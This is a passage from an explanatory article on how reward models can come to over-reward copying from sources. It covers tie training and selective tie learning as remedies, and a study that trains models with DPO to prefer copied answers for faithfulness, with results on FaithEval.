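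To adapt this to copying, a developer could take the rejected answer "Mill Lane bridge is shutting because a lorry hit it" and rewrite it as "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs after a lorry hit it." The new version copies 14 words in a row from the source, but the lorry is still invented, so an accurate paraphrase should still be preferred. Because copying appears only in the rejected answers, a reward model trained on many such pairs might learn to penalise all quotation, including quotation that readers want.

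*Tie training* avoids rewarding copying by treating copied and paraphrased text equally. Thornley and colleagues describe collecting pairs of equally good responses, then training with either response equally likely to be labeled the winner. For copying, each pair would consist of a copied sentence and an equally accurate paraphrase.

For a reward model, let m be the difference between its scores for the two responses. The average loss over both labels is

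−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This is smallest when m = 0, so ties push the model towards scoring the two wordings equally.

In the earlier example of a judge that prefers copies 60% of the time, adding one tie for every original pair would reduce the copies' overall win rate to 55% and the gap in reward from 0.41 to 0.20. At β = 0.1, the policy's copying rate would then end at about 45% instead of 86%. With three ties per original pair, it would end at about 23%. These figures assume that copying is the only difference the reward model can detect. If it can also detect what makes an answer good, ties can make it rely more on those qualities and less on copying.

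Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that ties can reduce reliance on irrelevant features without weakening what the policy learns about quality. In their experiments, which did not test copying, language models also relied less on such features and lost no accuracy on ordinary test data.

Ties that need human checking are expensive, so it helps to choose them well. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally. Under the paper's assumptions, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the policy's scores for the two responses. A tie with a gap of 2 is therefore about 19 times as useful as one with a gap of 0.4. In the paper's experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features as much as a larger number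 of randomly chosen ties.

This selection rule has a drawback for copying, because a large gap between a copy and its paraphrase may mean either that the model is biased or that it has detected a mistake in the paraphrase. The pairs with the largest gaps therefore need the most careful human checks. Thornley and colleagues accept a similar limit in a discussion of the method, agreeing that ties can't take training beyond the best available measure of quality, though ties can reduce reliance on cruder cues. If a checker that penalizes paraphrases decided which pairs were equal, it would discard many of the ties that could correct the bias.

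### The case for copying

Long and colleagues want models to copy more because they are concerned that models often ignore the passages they receive and answer from memory. They train a model to prefer heavily copied answers, on the theory that this teaches it to rely on the passages.

For each question, the researchers generate three conventional answers and three that copy heavily. One of the copied answers comes from a loop in which a writer model revises its draft after comments on copying, faithfulness and relevance. The researchers filter the answers using automatic scores, and an LLM judge ranks those that remain. Where a correct short answer is available, they append it to the best copied response and wrong answers to the other copied ones. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the best response. The whole process uses only 365 questions.

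The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice questions whose passages contradict common knowledge and whose correct choice is the one that matches the passage. The trained models scored 89.3% to 92.8%, beating the best competing method by 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points. With ordinary passages from two other collections, average accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

Copying contributed to these gains, but it was not the only reason for them. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, although the researchers tested on different FaithEval questions. The largest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, where neither competing method involved further training. In separate tests, leaving out the appended answers often lowered accuracy close to the untrained model's level. Leaving out the heavily copied responses also lowered accuracy.

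Copying helped most when the evidence was explicit. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where experts had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues reason that ambiguous passages may contain no sentence that settles the question.

Selective copying also differs from reproducing everything. One competing method copied almost all of its output, with a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, but its responses included the right answer only 17.9% of the time on FaithEval. The model trained to copy had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, and its responses included the right answer 37.2% of the time.

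These results are compatible with the failures of ordinary faithfulness rewards. Long and colleagues mostly tested whether a model picked the answer given in its passages. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model's own sentences were reliable and whether its answers still informed the reader. Copying can help a model that ignores its sources but still be a poor way to explain what several sources say together.

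Exact wording matters most when a small change alters the meaning. A paraphrase that turns "may" into "must" changes a legal duty, and one that rounds a dose could harm a patient. Long and colleagues give the example of rare diseases, where a doctor may not know enough to notice an error. Copying is also right when a user asks for a quotation. But if the source is wrong, copying repeats the error, and Long and colleagues warn that their method may do this.

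ASC would be a bad reward for such requests, because it gives a requested quotation the same credit as an invented claim. Pham and colleagues point out that ordinary faithfulness rewards already encourage quotation where an application needs it. A system that handles both kinds of request could apply the copy test only when the user wants an explanation. It could also require the model to put copied text in quotation marks, check that text by string matching, and apply ASC only to the sentences around it. The judge would still need to read each quotation in its original context, because an exactly copied quotation can still mislead.
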